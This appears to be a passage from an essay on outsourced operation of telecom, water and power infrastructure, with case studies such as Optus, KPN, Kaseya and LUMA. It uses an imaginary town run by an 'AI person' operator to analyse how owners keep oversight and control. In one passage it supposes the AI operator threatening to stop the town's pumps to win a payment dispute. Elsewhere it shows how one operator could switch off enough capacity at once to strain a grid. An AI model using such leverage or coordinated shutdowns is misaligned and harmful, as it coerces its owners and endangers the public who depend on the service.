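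He also preferred a contractor that sold him equipment. He argued that a pure service company would never agree to a penalty larger than its profit, whereas a 2% penalty hurts a supplier with billions of dollars in orders. An AI person that supplied only labour under an O&M contract would have the same weakness, since the owner could take little from it beyond its fee.

Airtel expanded the arrangement in 2011, when it extended Ericsson's contract for five years across 15 circles (Bharti Airtel, 2011). This put Ericsson in charge of most of the network in India and the prepaid account system, then used by more than 170 million customers. Airtel had also outsourced its computer systems, giving IBM a ten-year contract in 2004 that Network Computing's *IBM Inks Deal With Indian Telecom Company* (2004) valued at $700 million to $750 million, with payments linked to a percentage of Airtel's revenue.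 Forrester's *Bharti Airtel Finally Says “Yes” To IBM* reports that the renewal was for only five years and that Airtel planned to build up its own technical skills. The revenue share had suited Airtel when it had about four million subscribers and needed to grow quickly, but was less suitable once the company was many times that size.

### Sprint moves 6,000 people to Ericsson

Sprint was losing customers when it signed a seven-year contract with Ericsson in July 2009. The Associated Press' *Sprint Nextel signs networking deal with Ericsson* (2009) reported the deal as a way to cut costs. The contract was worth between $4.5 billion and $5 billion, or about $640 million to $710 million a year. Around 6,000 Sprint employees were to join an Ericsson subsidiary in Kansas and keep doing the same work on the same network.

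Ericsson's *Sprint gains Network Advantage* (2009), the press release for the deal, states that Sprint kept "full ownership and control" of its network assets. Ericsson would take over day-to-day services, maintenance, and provisioning (setting up connections for customers), and would supply the processes and tools for managing the national network. Sprint kept strategy, investment, the choice of technology and suppliers, and all dealings with customers. "Control" here must mean the power to decide what the network will become, since operational control went to Ericsson along with the staff.

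International Business Times' *Ericsson to manage Sprint network in $4.5-$5bln deal* reports that Sprint kept about 2,000 people for network matters, so perhaps three-quarters of its network staff left. This is a much deeper change than an operations and maintenance contract at a waterworks, where the fitters usually stay on the town's payroll. Sprint's head of networks said the savings would come from Ericsson's expertise and technology, not from moving the workers, but he declined to estimate them, so it is hard to judge whether the deal paid for itself.

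When the contract's term ended in 2016, Sprint and Ericsson renewed only parts of it, as Ericsson (2016) announced. Fierce Network's *Sprint to take on some Ericsson employees* reports that Sprint took back network service assurance, which keeps the service running properly, and that some of Ericsson's employees moved to Sprint to do this work.

### What happens in a network operations centre

The contractor's staff work mainly in a network operations centre (NOC), a control room for a telecom network. When a base station loses power or a cable breaks, many pieces of equipment raise alarms at once. Software groups the alarms, and an engineer works out the likely cause and opens a ticket, a record used to track the fault until someone fixes it. The engineer may restart the equipment remotely, reroute traffic or send a repair crew. More senior engineers change the network's settings and install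 new software, usually at night and after a review in which the owner may take part. An urgent repair can't wait for that review, so the NOC normally has standing permission to act first and report afterwards.

A NOC does not need to be near the network. Under a contract announced in June 2025, Ericsson manages Airtel's network throughout India from its own centralised NOC, which RCR Wireless' *Ericsson wins Airtel gig to manage Indian 4G, 5G from single NOC* describes as a single centre. According to Bharti Airtel (2025), the work includes 4G and 5G, home broadband over the mobile network, private networks for businesses, and network slicing, which divides one physical network into several virtual ones. The operations are "intent-based", meaning staff specify a result, such as a minimum speed for a service, and automated software chooses the settings. Airtel still owns the network, 21 years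 after the first contract.

Airtel claims more than 550 million customers across 15 countries, but the contract covers only India, so fewer than that depend on this network operations center. Most counts of subscribers on outsourced networks come from the contractors, who benefit from reporting large numbers. Ericsson said in 2009 that the networks it managed served more than 275 million subscribers worldwide. That was more than five times the 49 million customers Sprint had at the time.

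### One console for many clients

Large telecom contracts give the contractor deep access to a few networks. A managed service provider for ordinary computer systems normally connects to its many clients through remote monitoring and management software.

The MSP first installs a small program, called an agent, on each of the client's computers. The agent runs with the highest privileges on the machine because it has to install updates and repair faults without anyone at the keyboard. It opens an outgoing connection to the MSP's server. Most firewalls block incoming connections from the internet but allow those that start inside, so the client doesn't need to open its firewall for each repair. The agent reports the machine's condition and checks the server for new tasks.

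A technician at the MSP sees all the clients on one console and can sort their machines into groups, such as every server with a certain version of an operating system. To close a security hole, the technician writes a short script and sends it to a group, and the agent on each machine downloads and runs it. If the MSP serves 200 utilities with 50 machines each, a single command can reach 10,000 machines within minutes, even if the script is faulty or malicious.

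How far an MSP's access reaches into the physical plant depends on the client. Many utilities separate their office computers from their operational technology, so an agent on a billing clerk's computer can't open a valve. But if the MSP also maintains the server from which operators control the pumps, or the firewall between the two networks, its privileged access may extend to the pumps. The contract may describe all of this as computer support, and managers at the utility and the MSP may not have thought of it as running a waterworks.

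### Why owners outsource

Cost is the most obvious reason, and much of the saving comes from sharing staff. Staffing a single post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or at least four full-time employees, and five or more allowing for holidays and illness. A wind farm with ten turbines can't justify that expense, but a control centre can spread the same five people over fifty farms. The contractor is cheaper because it has many clients, which also gives it control of many sites at once. A rule limiting each contractor to a few clients would therefore remove some of the saving.

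Owners also hire contractors for skills they lack. Price told Hibberd that visitors from Asia-Pacific operators were often about to build a 3G network with no experience of 3G, and wanted a contractor who had done it before. European visitors were more likely to have an old network and too many staff, and wanted to spend less. The town in the example is more like the Asia-Pacific operators.

Outside a concession, the owner still pays for most investment, so access to capital is a weaker reason to hire a contractor than it may seem. The World Bank recommends leases where private equity and commercial debt are not available and the authority wants to combine public finance with private management. Airtel's contract with Ericsson spread its payments over time, but the project still required borrowing, and Rediff reports a bank loan of $300 million to fund it. An AI person could enter the market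 for O&M contracts without the savings it would need to buy a plant.

American tax law gives public owners another reason to keep title while a contractor does the work. Cities and towns often pay for waterworks with bonds whose interest is exempt from federal income tax, so investors accept a lower rate. A town can endanger the exemption if it sells the works to a private company or lets one use them too much, and an operating contract can count as private use. Internal Revenue Service guidance from 2017 describes contracts that do not endanger the exemption. Their term can be up to 30 years, or 80% of the property's expected life if that is shorter. The contractor's pay must be reasonable and must not include a share of the net profits, although it can include a bonus for meeting quality targets. The town must bear the risk of loss if the property is damaged.

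The guidance also requires the town to keep a significant degree of control, which it can do by approving the annual budget, capital spending, any sale of the property, customer rates and the general type of use. The town can meet these conditions without having a password to the control system.

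## What harm can an operator do that the owner cannot see or stop?

A town that hires a contractor to operate its waterworks reviews the plant a few times a year, mostly on paper, while the operator runs it continuously. Between reviews, the operator may make a bad decision or use access that the town doesn't know it has. An outsider may break into the operator's systems and reach the plant from there. The operator may also cut off service deliberately, perhaps to win a dispute about money. Owners of networks and equipment have reported problems of all four kinds, although the companies involved dispute several of the accounts. In each case, the owner's options depended on whether it noticed the problem and had its own means to intervene.

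### A firewall upgrade at Optus

On 18 September 2025, about three-quarters of the emergency calls to 000 (Triple Zero) from one part of Optus's network failed over almost 14 hours. Early reports linked the outage to four deaths, according to Information Age, and later ones to two. Optus is Australia's second-largest telecom company, and Nokia, a Finnish equipment maker, did much of the work of running its network. Nokia (2018) announced the arrangement as a five-year contract to manage and maintain key parts of the network.

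Optus's board commissioned an independent review from Kerry Schott, who found at least ten mistakes at Optus and Nokia. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), an engineer's commentary on the review, explains that Nokia was upgrading 18 firewalls, which filter traffic between networks, and that the first 15 upgrades had gone well. According to a detailed account reprinted by TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society, staff had not isolated any earlier firewall of this type during the programme, but an Optus engineer decided to isolate the 16th "to err on the side of caution". Isolation is safe only if someone diverts the traffic first. Optus asked Nokia's operations centre in Chennai, India, to lock the gateway that carried the calls, but did not clearly ask it to divert the traffic.

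Nokia's engineers then chose a procedure from 2022 that left out the diversion, although a newer version had been used at the same exchange weeks earlier. Three reviewers missed the omission. Nokia classified the job as having no impact, so it skipped a deeper engineering review. For reasons Schott could not explain, the companies split the work over two nights, which left the gateway locked for about 14 hours instead of six.

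When the engineers locked it shortly after midnight, ordinary calls failed briefly and were then rerouted, but most emergency calls were not. Because ordinary calls recovered, Optus never saw the usual sign of an outage, which is a large number of customers who can't phone anyone. It monitored emergency calls only as a national total, so a failure in a few states barely showed. Both companies received alerts soon after the work began. Nokia's engineers assumed theirs was a side effect of the upgrade, and Optus's engineers asked Nokia whether the two were connected, but nobody investigated. Later in the day, five customers told Optus they couldn't reach 000. The call-centre staff, following a script, passed none of these reports on.

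Optus tested emergency calls only after South Australia's ambulance service contacted it at 1:31 pm. At 2:20 pm Optus told Nokia to unlock the gateway, and calls worked again within minutes. By then callers had attempted 605 emergency calls, of which 150 had connected.

A phone that can't reach its own network should make an emergency call through a competitor's, but only 66 of the calls during the Optus outage did so. One likely reason is a timer that controls how long a phone keeps trying before it looks for another network. Optus had earlier cut it from 600 seconds to 10 because some Google phones were failing to reconnect to 000, and the shorter setting seems to have made this outage worse.

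Optus could have ended the failure at any time with a single instruction. It gave that instruction 49 minutes after the ambulance service called, but it had already gone more than 13 hours without knowing that anything was wrong. A contractual right to take over the network would not have helped during those hours.

Schott blamed a lack of care and of "disciplined adherence to procedure". Surfing Complexity objects that the engineer who did the work followed the chosen procedure exactly, and that the review never establishes why Nokia chose it. The objection is fair, though its author concedes that he doesn't know what constraints Schott worked under. Stricter targets and penalties might help if the engineers were simply careless. But if the error came from the way two companies pass work back and forth, the owner needs to know how the contractor's staff do their jobs, which a monthly performance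 score won't show. Schott's comments on the contract partly support this view. She thought morale in the offshore operation seemed poor, which might discourage staff from challenging a mistake.

RNZ (2025) reported that Nokia was not immediately available for comment when the review came out. Optus shares the blame because the faulty request came from Optus, and it has accepted "full accountability" (Optus, 2026). According to iTnews' *Optus fast-tracks network operations insourcing from Nokia*, Optus had already planned to take work back from Nokia by May 2027 and is now doing so sooner.

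In July 2026 the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the telecom regulator, took Optus Mobile to court over 1,005 alleged breaches of the rules on emergency calls (ACMA, 2026). Each breach carries a maximum penalty of A$250,000, so the theoretical maximum is about A$251 million. In its statement, Optus (2026) said only that it would respond in due course.

### Corrosion treatment in Pittsburgh

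Schott traced the Optus failure to a particular request. But the Pittsburgh Water and Sewer Authority (PWSA) and Veolia, the company that had managed it for three years, could not agree on who had made the decision in their case.

Waterworks treat water so that it dissolves less lead from old pipes. In 2014, while Veolia was managing the Pittsburgh Water and Sewer Authority (PWSA), the plant switched its treatment chemical from soda ash to caustic soda, then switched back in 2016. PublicSource reports that the change was illegal because nobody had tested how it might affect the water or obtained approval. Tests later found lead at up to 22 parts per billion, against a federal limit of 15.

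PWSA officials told the state that the soda ash feeder was obsolete and that caustic soda was cheaper. The Allegheny Front reports that Veolia's contract gave it half of any savings it achieved. Under such a contract, if a cheaper chemical saved $100,000 a year, the manager would keep $50,000, while the utility and its customers would bear any damage to pipes or health. Casson, an expert The Allegheny Front interviewed, thinks the drive to save money caused the rise in lead.

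Veolia denies responsibility. It told Pittsburgh City Paper that its team had neither initiated nor directed the change, that the change was not among its contract targets, and that it had received no payment as a result. The cause of the lead problem is also uncertain. Lead levels had been rising since 2007, seven years before the switch, so the new chemical may have worsened an existing problem or had less effect than critics believe.

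PWSA sued in 2016 for up to $12.5 million over the chemicals, faulty meters and inaccurate bills. The parties settled. According to Bauder's *PWSA settles lawsuit, set to save nearly $5 million*, the agreement included $500,000 for a fund to help customers who struggle to pay. The settlement did not establish who had ordered the change.

Even if Veolia's account is correct, PWSA was badly placed to notice the problem. Pittsburgh City Paper quotes a claim that neither the utility's board nor the city heard about the change. A laboratory employee told PublicSource that lead testing took place only every few years. PWSA also gave up its laboratory's certification in 2015 after the state objected to its testing methods. Unlike a blocked emergency call, which fails immediately, a change in corrosion treatment can take months to affect tap water, and the effect is then detected only if someone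 takes samples and tests them properly.

The imaginary town could have the same problem, because its own staff take orders from the AI person. If someone changed a chemical and people fell ill, each side could blame the other unless the plant had recorded who gave the order.

### Huawei's access at KPN

Missing records were also a problem at KPN, a Dutch telecom company. In 2009, as KPN prepared to have the Chinese manufacturer Huawei manage all the Chinese equipment in its mobile network, it asked the consultancy Capgemini to assess the risks. KPN never published Capgemini's 2010 report, but the newspaper de Volkskrant obtained a copy and quoted from it in April 2021.

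In a passage reproduced by Computer Weekly, Capgemini concluded that Huawei's staff could listen to KPN mobile numbers without authorisation or limit, both from KPN's buildings and from China, and knew which numbers were under surveillance. The network had 6.5 million users, and Huawei could have listened to the prime minister's calls, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei could have eavesdropped on Dutch mobile network’s calls, report says*. NL Times' *Huawei was able to eavesdrop on Dutch mobile network KPN* (2021) quotes another passage, which describes an ability to shut the network down. Capgemini was writing before the full handover, so Huawei apparently already had this access as an equipment supplier.

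KPN acknowledged the report but said it had found no evidence of eavesdropping, according to City A.M.'s *Huawei and Dutch telecoms firm hit back over spying report*. KPN added that no supplier has "unauthorised, uncontrolled or unlimited" access to its systems. Huawei said it had never had access to the conversations of the prime minister or anyone else in the country, according to Converge Digest's *Dutch report* (2021).

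None of the published passages proves that anyone at Huawei listened to a call. But KPN's failure to find evidence is weak reassurance because, according to The Conversation, KPN lacked the records to establish how often Huawei's staff had used the access. KPN's statement about its suppliers is in the present tense and describes 2021, so it doesn't directly contradict a report on the network eleven years earlier.

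Capgemini's report also suggests why an owner might not disclose such access. It warned that KPN Mobile's existence would be in serious danger if the facts became known, because the government might revoke its permits and customers might lose confidence. According to NL Times, KPN kept the report secret because its conclusions were so alarming. A regulator that relies on owners to report problems with their contractors may therefore be least likely to hear about the most serious ones.

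### Kaseya and its customers' customers

An owner can also be harmed through a contractor that means no harm and has made no unusual decision. On 2 July 2021 a criminal group attacked users of VSA, a remote management product that Kaseya makes for managed service providers. The group used ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

Kaseya said the attack affected fewer than 60 of its direct customers but up to 1,500 businesses downstream (The Record, *Kaseya*). In another statement, quoted by Security Affairs, it put the number of direct customers at about 50. *Kaseya Ransomware Attack 'Going to Be Another SolarWinds'* (Gately, 2021) reports that about 35 of those were managed service providers. A total of 1,500 would mean 25 downstream businesses for each direct customer if 60 were affected, or 30 if 50 were. If all the downstream businesses were clients of the 35 providers,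 the average was about 43 per provider. These ratios are upper estimates because 1,500 was Kaseya's upper limit.

The attackers claimed to have infected more than a million devices. That is hard to reconcile with Kaseya's figures, since it would mean an average of almost 700 devices at each of 1,500 businesses, many of which had fewer than 30 employees. Both had a reason to distort the scale of the attack, the attackers by exaggerating it and Kaseya by minimising it, but Kaseya's account seems more plausible.

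Kaseya also said that the attack had never threatened critical infrastructure, and described typical victims as dentists' offices, small accountants and restaurants. If so, that was because the affected service providers happened to have small businesses as clients. A provider with 43 water utilities on its console would have exposed all of them in the same way. The attack also reached only 1,500 of the 800,000 to one million small businesses whose computers Kaseya's customers managed, or less than 0.2%.

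Kaseya (2021) said its quick response, which began within an hour of the first warnings, saved thousands of businesses. But the response also left service providers that had escaped the ransomware without one of their main tools for more than a week. The company shut down the servers it hosted for customers, although it had no evidence that the attackers had reached any customer through them, and told customers with their own servers to switch those off too. It began restoring service only on 11 July, according to *Kaseya Ransomware Attack*, guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Many of the service providers' clients had probably never heard of Kaseya and had no contract with it, so they could neither check its security beforehand nor press it to hurry.

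### Inverters that stopped working

When a supplier deliberately cuts off a service, the owner usually notices at once but may not be able to restore it. In November 2024, some solar inverters made by Deye, a Chinese manufacturer, stopped working in the United States and displayed a message instead. Deye also supplies the hardware and software for inverters that an American company, Sol-Ark, sells under its own name. EG4 Electronics (2024), a competitor, wrote that the messages mentioned exclusivity agreements, which suggests that the shutdown arose from a dispute over who could sell Deye's products in the country.

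The two companies' accounts conflict. According to BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*, Sol-Ark said that it had no control over Deye's actions and had not supplied the disabled inverters. It offered their owners equivalent models at a reduced price until the end of the year. According to heise online's *Photovoltaics*, Deye said that only "a few inverters" had displayed a message, all of them in the United States, and that it had not remotely controlled or affected them. It is therefore unclear how many households lost power.

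A check in the inverters' own software that disables units outside their permitted sales region could explain much of this. Deye could then have truthfully denied sending a command. But BornCity also reports that only inverters without an internet connection kept working, which suggests a remote connection played some part.

On either explanation, the households owned their inverters and had no part in any dispute between the companies. A disabled inverter can leave an off-grid house without mains-voltage power, and a discount on a new one is poor compensation. Anyone who can disable an inverter from another country has much of the power that Hart and Moore identify with ownership, the power to exclude others from using it, even though the household still holds title.

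The town's operator would have similar leverage. If the town withheld a bonus after a bad year, the AI person could threaten to stop the pumps until it was paid. The town might have an excellent legal case, but it would have to weigh the bonus against even one day without water, so the threat alone might be enough.

### Sixty small portfolios

The danger to a national grid depends on the total generating capacity that one party can switch off at once, since a single household's inverter makes no difference.

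Supply and demand on a grid must match from second to second. When a large power station fails, the frequency of the alternating current drops below its normal 50 hertz, and other power stations and batteries automatically increase their output. Under the European Union's 2017 guideline on operating transmission systems, continental Europe's grid holds enough of this fast reserve to cover a sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors.

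Suppose a contractor operates 60 portfolios of wind and solar farms, each with a different owner and a capacity of 50 megawatts. Its control centre has credentials that can stop every site. By stopping them all at once, it could remove up to 3,000 megawatts, as much power as the fast reserve can replace. Each owner has handed over control of less than 2% of that total, so it could reasonably think its own contract unimportant. It may not know about the other 59 contracts, and laws that apply only above a certain size may not cover any of the 60 portfolios.

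This example assumes that all the farms are running at full output. At 30% of capacity, the 60 portfolios would supply only 900 megawatts, and the contractor would need 200 of them to reach 3,000. It also assumes that all the farms are connected to the Continental grid, which excludes Great Britain, Ireland and most of the Nordic region, and that they stop within seconds. A decline over an hour would give grid operators time to start other plants. Finally, it assumes that nothing at the sites can override the command. If the controllers at a third of the sites rejected it, the loss would be 2,000 megawatts, and if technicians could restart the other farms by hand, the outage would be shorter.

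Even if all these assumptions hold, the grid should survive, because it is designed to withstand a loss of 3,000 megawatts. But it would have little fast reserve left. If the contractor had 70 portfolios, or an unrelated power station failed in the same minute, the loss would exceed the design limit. If the frequency falls far enough, automatic equipment disconnects some customers to prevent a wider collapse.

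With batteries, the contractor would need fewer clients. A battery can swing from full discharge to full charge, so thirty 50-megawatt batteries would be enough.

An operator could meet the condition of simultaneous action by accident. Nokia's engineers were upgrading Optus's firewalls one at a time, so the mistake at the sixteenth firewall affected only part of the country. An operator that sent the same faulty update to all sixty portfolios at once could stop them all.

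Some inverter makers already have remote access to far more capacity than this imaginary contractor. The consultancy DNV studied this risk for the trade association SolarPower Europe. According to Energy Global's *New report*, DNV found that a targeted compromise of 3 gigawatts (3,000 megawatts) could have significant implications for Europe's grid, and that more than a dozen manufacturers control well above that amount. DNV assessed 14 areas of risk and rated three critical, six high and five medium. SolarPower Europe's *New report* summarises the remedies, which include limits on remote control from outside the EU.

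pv Europe cites the same study for the two largest Chinese suppliers, Huawei and Sungrow, which together have remote access to 168 gigawatts of solar capacity in Europe. That is 56 times the reserve, or as much as 3,360 of the contractor's portfolios. The figure appears in an article about a call for EU action on inverters, and it is easy to misread. It measures installed capacity, and solar panels produce nothing at night. Some of the capacity is probably outside the Continental grid, and access for updates may not always include an immediate off switch. But these reservations would have to be very large to remove the concern. On a dull day, when the panels were producing a tenth of their capacity, they would still supply 16.8 gigawatts, and the loss of less than a fifth of that would use up the reserve.

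The manufacturers also get their access differently from the contractor. Each of the sixty owners signed an operating contract with the contractor, so a regulator could in principle collect the contracts and add up the megawatts. An inverter maker's access comes with the equipment, often through an installer, and the owner of the panels may have no contract with the maker. A regulator that counted only operating contracts would find the contractor's 3 gigawatts but could miss most of the manufacturers' 168.

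## Can the owner take control back?

An owner that discovers one of these problems can try to replace the operator. This is its main protection, but it does little good if the owner can't run the system itself or find anyone else who can. Puerto Rico's government sued in December 2025 to remove the company that runs its power lines and won in the island's Supreme Court in November 2026, but the company was still running the grid in early December.

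### How LUMA's temporary contract lost its end date

The Puerto Rico Electric Power Authority (PREPA), a public corporation, owns the island's power lines and substations. LUMA Energy, a consortium of Atco of Calgary and Quanta Services of Houston, operates them. A separate company, Genera PR, runs the power stations.

PREPA and the public agency that oversees public-private partnerships signed a 15-year O&M contract with LUMA on 22 June 2020. The contract could take full effect only once PREPA left bankruptcy, so on the same day the parties also signed a supplemental contract that let LUMA begin work before then. LUMA took over the grid in June 2021.

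The supplemental contract made it easy for the government to end the arrangement. If PREPA was still bankrupt after 18 months, on 30 November 2022, both contracts would end automatically, without a court decision, unless the parties agreed to an extension. The interim terms also paid LUMA more. The figures come from the complaint that began the partnerships agency and PREPA's lawsuit, Autoridad para las Alianzas Público-Privadas' *Demanda jurada de sentencia declaratoria e injunction preliminar* (2025). LUMA received a fixed $115 million a year whether or not it met performance targets, whereas the main contract would have paid $70 million in its first year and up to $13 million more for meeting them. With inflation, the interim fee had reached $139 million by the end of 2025.

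On the day the contracts were due to end, the parties signed a letter that extended them until PREPA left bankruptcy under a plan "reasonably acceptable to Operator". The contracts now had no end date, and LUMA had a say in when lower-paying terms would take effect. The word "reasonably" would presumably have stopped LUMA from rejecting a plan without good reason. But the government had given up the option of letting the contracts expire and, according to the complaint, got nothing in return.

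The letter also had weak approvals. A 2018 law on the electricity system required both public-interest members of the partnerships agency's board to vote in favour. Both abstained, which the law counted as voting against. PREPA's executive director refused to sign, so the chairman of its board signed instead. Nobody obtained a certificate from the energy regulator.

### Suing for the passwords

Jenniffer González promised to cancel LUMA's contract when she ran for governor. The partnerships agency and PREPA sued on 11 December 2025, and she and her government filed their own suit five days later. Both suits argued that the 2022 letter was void, and neither depended on proving that LUMA had run the grid badly. González said she also had evidence of breaches but was using the fastest route, according to El Nuevo Día's *Jenniffer González defiende la estrategia legal de la demanda contra LUMA*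 (2025).

The first suit also asked the court to order LUMA to hand over 33 categories of information within 48 hours. These included staff lists and pay, operating manuals, current network maps, inspection results, the customer database, and the bank accounts that received customers' payments. The owner, PREPA, also wanted the passwords and a list of all the software used to run the grid. PREPA may have had some of this already, since lawyers often request material their clients have, but the complaint called it indispensable for running the system.

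A judge refused an emergency order the next day. In July 2026 the trial court refused a longer-term one, according to Tribunal Supremo de Puerto Rico's *Autoridad para las Alianzas Público Privadas v. Luma Energy, LLC* (2026). The trial court reasoned that an injunction is not a means of obtaining documents and that the owner could get them in the ordinary way if it won. The owner therefore couldn't use an injunction to prepare a replacement while the case continued, even though it had brought the case to get a replacement.

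LUMA countersued on 23 June 2026, alleging bad faith and deceit, among other things. It reportedly claimed at least $4.5 billion if the government terminated the contract. *Puerto Rico Court Voids Power Grid Extension* (2026), a Rio Times article by an automated newsroom, reports that LUMA told the court voiding the extension could cost about $1.3 billion, which the governor called false. The two figures may measure different things, and no court has tested either. But even $1.3 billion is more than nine years of LUMA's current fee, so an owner would have to take the threat seriously.

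LUMA also had a respectable defence. It argued that the government had vouched for the extension, based on a legal opinion that the partnerships agency had commissioned, and had then treated the extension as valid for three years. It added that the government had no transition plan and no other operator, and that hundreds of building projects were under way, most of them federally funded.

### What the Supreme Court decided

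The Supreme Court took over both cases in August 2026 without waiting for a trial. On 25 November it declared the letter void by five votes to four.

Primera Hora's *Supremo cancela el contrato de LUMA y ordena una transición* reports the majority's reasons. The letter had changed the original contracts so much that it needed the same approvals they did, but it had neither the two public-interest votes nor the regulator's certificate. It also exceeded the legal limits on how long such partnerships may last, and it left some obligations to LUMA's sole discretion, which Puerto Rican law forbids.

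The court let the two 2020 contracts stand and treated them as the last valid source of the parties' obligations, including LUMA's duty to cooperate in a handover. The handover must be complete within a year of the ruling. A trial court will supervise it and hear any remaining claims between the parties, so the government may still have to pay LUMA a large sum.

Justice Martínez Torres, who dissented, thought the extension valid because it was not a new transaction and needed no new approvals. In his view the government should not benefit from its own failure to meet its obligations. He also objected to the court's use of the contracts' handover terms, and argued that judicial supervision of the handover breached the separation of powers. Justice Colón Pérez wrote that the decision undermined confidence in government contracts, and that the court should have considered its effects on PREPA's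 debt, the cost of the transition and the continuity of service. Both criticised the lack of an oral hearing. Justice Kolthoff had argued in August that a trial court should first establish the facts. He pointed out that the government wanted the contract annulled but wanted LUMA to keep operating until a successor was ready.

Kolthoff's point applies to any owner in this position. The ruling ended LUMA's right to stay indefinitely, but LUMA's staff still ran the control room, and nobody wanted them to walk out. Residual control and operational control remained with different parties after the ruling.

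### A year to find a successor

The federal board that oversees Puerto Rico's finances warned that the government had no clear plan and no company capable of serving the whole grid (El Nuevo Día, *Enorme incertidumbre*, 2026). The governor has set up a committee that includes two former heads of PREPA to help, but her government will invite bids only once the ruling is final (Primera Hora, *Gobernadora detalla cómo será la transición tras la salida de LUMA*). On 3 December LUMA said it would ask the court the following Monday to reconsider (NotiCel, *LUMA solicitará reconsideración al Supremo el lunes*, 2026). It has not ruled out going to federal court (Metro Puerto Rico, *LUMA acudirá al Supremo para solicitar reconsideración por la cancelación*, 2026).

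The headline of a report by Guillama Capella (2026), *Un año no va a ser suficiente*, predicts that a year will not be enough for the handover. The previous handover supports that prediction. LUMA signed its contract in June 2020 and took over in June 2021, so the process took more than eleven months even though the operator had already been chosen and the owner was willing. This time the year must also include a tender, and LUMA is contesting its dismissal.

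PREPA can't simply take the work back. The Financial Oversight and Management Board for Puerto Rico's *Ruling on Puerto Rico Government vs Luma* (2026) notes that both the 2018 law and PREPA's fiscal plan require private operators. The government says it is not considering a return to public operation for now (The Rio Times' *Puerto Rico Will Name Firms to Run Its Grid* (2026)). PREPA would also struggle to find the staff. When LUMA arrived in 2021, many PREPA employees moved to other government jobs instead of joining it, and LUMA now employs more than 4,100 people, according to Primera Hora's *Seguiremos trabajando*.

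A new operator won't necessarily reduce power cuts. ABC Color's *Gobernadora de Puerto Rico detalla la transición para cambiar de empresa eléctrica* (2026) reports that González listed failures in July, August and September 2026 that each cut off between 180,000 and 200,000 customers. But on the day of the ruling, Ramón Luis Nieves, a former senator who specialises in energy, had said in Primera Hora's *La salida de LUMA abre una nueva interrogante* that the recent trouble came mostly from a shortage of generation, which LUMA doesn't manage. He also noted that the case wasn't about whether LUMA had met its obligations. The government got out of the contract because its predecessors had handled the 2022 letter badly. If the proper approvals had been in place, it might have had to prove in detail that LUMA was at fault for power cuts that also involved another company's power stations.

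### Long Island kept its operator and Atlanta did not

The Long Island Power Authority (LIPA), a public body in New York State, owns a grid with about 1.1 million customers. PSEG Long Island, a subsidiary of a New Jersey utility company, operates it. In August 2020, Tropical Storm Isaias cut power to more than half of LIPA's customers. PSEG Long Island's outage-tracking system broke down, and many customers couldn't get through to report an outage.

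LIPA sued for $70 million that December. It considered finding another operator or running the grid itself, but eventually settled and renegotiated. Under the revised contract, which took effect in 2022, about half of the operator's annual fee depends on its performance, and LIPA has stronger rights to inspect the operator's work. LIPA invited bids for the next contract in 2024. The following year it turned down Quanta, one of LUMA's two parent companies, and extended PSEG Long Island's term instead.

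LIPA could still credibly threaten to end the contract. Most of the people who run the grid work for a service company that is separate from PSEG's other businesses and can be transferred to LIPA or a new operator. A similar transfer took place in 2014, when most of the workforce moved from the previous operator, National Grid, to PSEG Long Island. The computer systems were harder to transfer because some were shared with PSEG's business in New Jersey. After the storm, LIPA pressed for the systems to be separated. A threat to dismiss an operator is more convincing if the owner can keep the software running afterwards.

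Atlanta took back control of its drinking water system by ending a contract early. United Water began running the system in 1999 under a 20-year contract worth a little over $20 million a year. The city later complained about discoloured water and a backlog of repairs. United Water replied that the pipes were in far worse condition than the city had told it, and asked for more money. In January 2003 the two sides agreed to dissolve the contract, and within months the city was running the system again.

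Several things made Atlanta's exit quick. The contract was only four years old, so many people who knew the system had recently worked for the city. The city had also never stopped running its own sewers, so it still had managers and engineers who knew how to operate a utility. It didn't need to hold a tender because it took over the work itself. United Water was losing money on the contract and had little reason to fight for the other sixteen years, whereas LUMA earned more under its interim terms than it would have under the permanent ones. Leaving might have been much harder for Atlanta if the contractor had been making good money or the contract had been in its fifteenth year.

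### Hold-up

Economists call this problem hold-up. One side makes a commitment that is hard to reverse, and the other uses that dependence to demand better terms. Oliver Williamson argued that awarding a contract can weaken later competition for the work, a change he called the fundamental transformation. Ten firms may compete for the town's operating contract, but once the winner has learned how the plant behaves and trained its staff there, the other nine can no longer compete on equal terms.

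In 1976, Oliver Williamson used the cable television franchise in Oakland, California, to show how hard it can be to replace a contractor. The city chose the lowest bidder. The winner then ran into higher costs and long delays, and the city relaxed the franchise terms instead of starting again with another company.

The cost of switching lets the present operator charge more than a rival would. Suppose a rival would run the town's waterworks for €1 million a year, but changing operators would cost €3 million in new software, duplicated staff and lost records. If the town can spread that cost over five years, switching adds €600,000 a year, so the present operator can charge up to €1.6 million a year before the town would save money by leaving. In general, it can charge the rival's price plus *S*/*T*, where *S* is the switching cost and *T* is the number of years over which the town can spread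 it. This leaves out interest and assumes that the contract lets the operator reopen the price. An operator bound to a fixed price could still exploit its position by letting the service get worse.

The town can also hold up the operator. Once an operator has paid for training useful only in one place, the town could press it to accept less for its work, as with the chef on Hart and Moore's yacht. LUMA makes this kind of argument when it complains that it invested in reliance on an extension the government later disowned. If a town makes dismissal too easy, no operator might be willing to invest in learning how its plant works.

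### Savings that the contract does not mention

Price is only part of the difficulty, because an operator can also save money in ways the contract doesn't forbid. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models this for public services, with prisons as the main example. The person in charge can put effort *e* into cutting costs and effort *i* into improving the service, and no contract can specify either. Cutting costs saves *c*(*e*) but reduces quality by an amount worth *b*(*e*) to the public. Improvements are worth β(*i*).

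Society gains from more cost-cutting only until the extra saving, minus the extra damage, equals the extra effort, or *c*′(*e*) − *b*′(*e*) = 1. A private contractor who controls the asset keeps the saving and doesn't bear the damage, so he cuts costs too far, until *c*′(*e*) = 1. He also does too little to improve the service. He must ask the government to pay for an improvement and gets only half its value in the bargaining, so he stops at ½β′(*i*) = 1, short of the best level for society, β′(*i*) = 1.

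A public employee needs approval for either kind of change. The government could carry out part of his idea without him, so he can bargain only over the fraction λ that depends on him, and he receives half of that. He therefore puts too little effort into both. In this model, contracting out is a poor choice when cost-cutting can do serious damage that the contract can't rule out, and a better one when improvements matter a great deal.

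Suppose an operator spends €40,000 on working out how to use a cheaper chemical, which saves €100,000 a year but does €80,000 of damage to the pipes. The operator gains €60,000 in the first year, but everyone together loses €20,000. A public employee wouldn't spend the €40,000, because he could get at most half of the €20,000 that remains after the damage.

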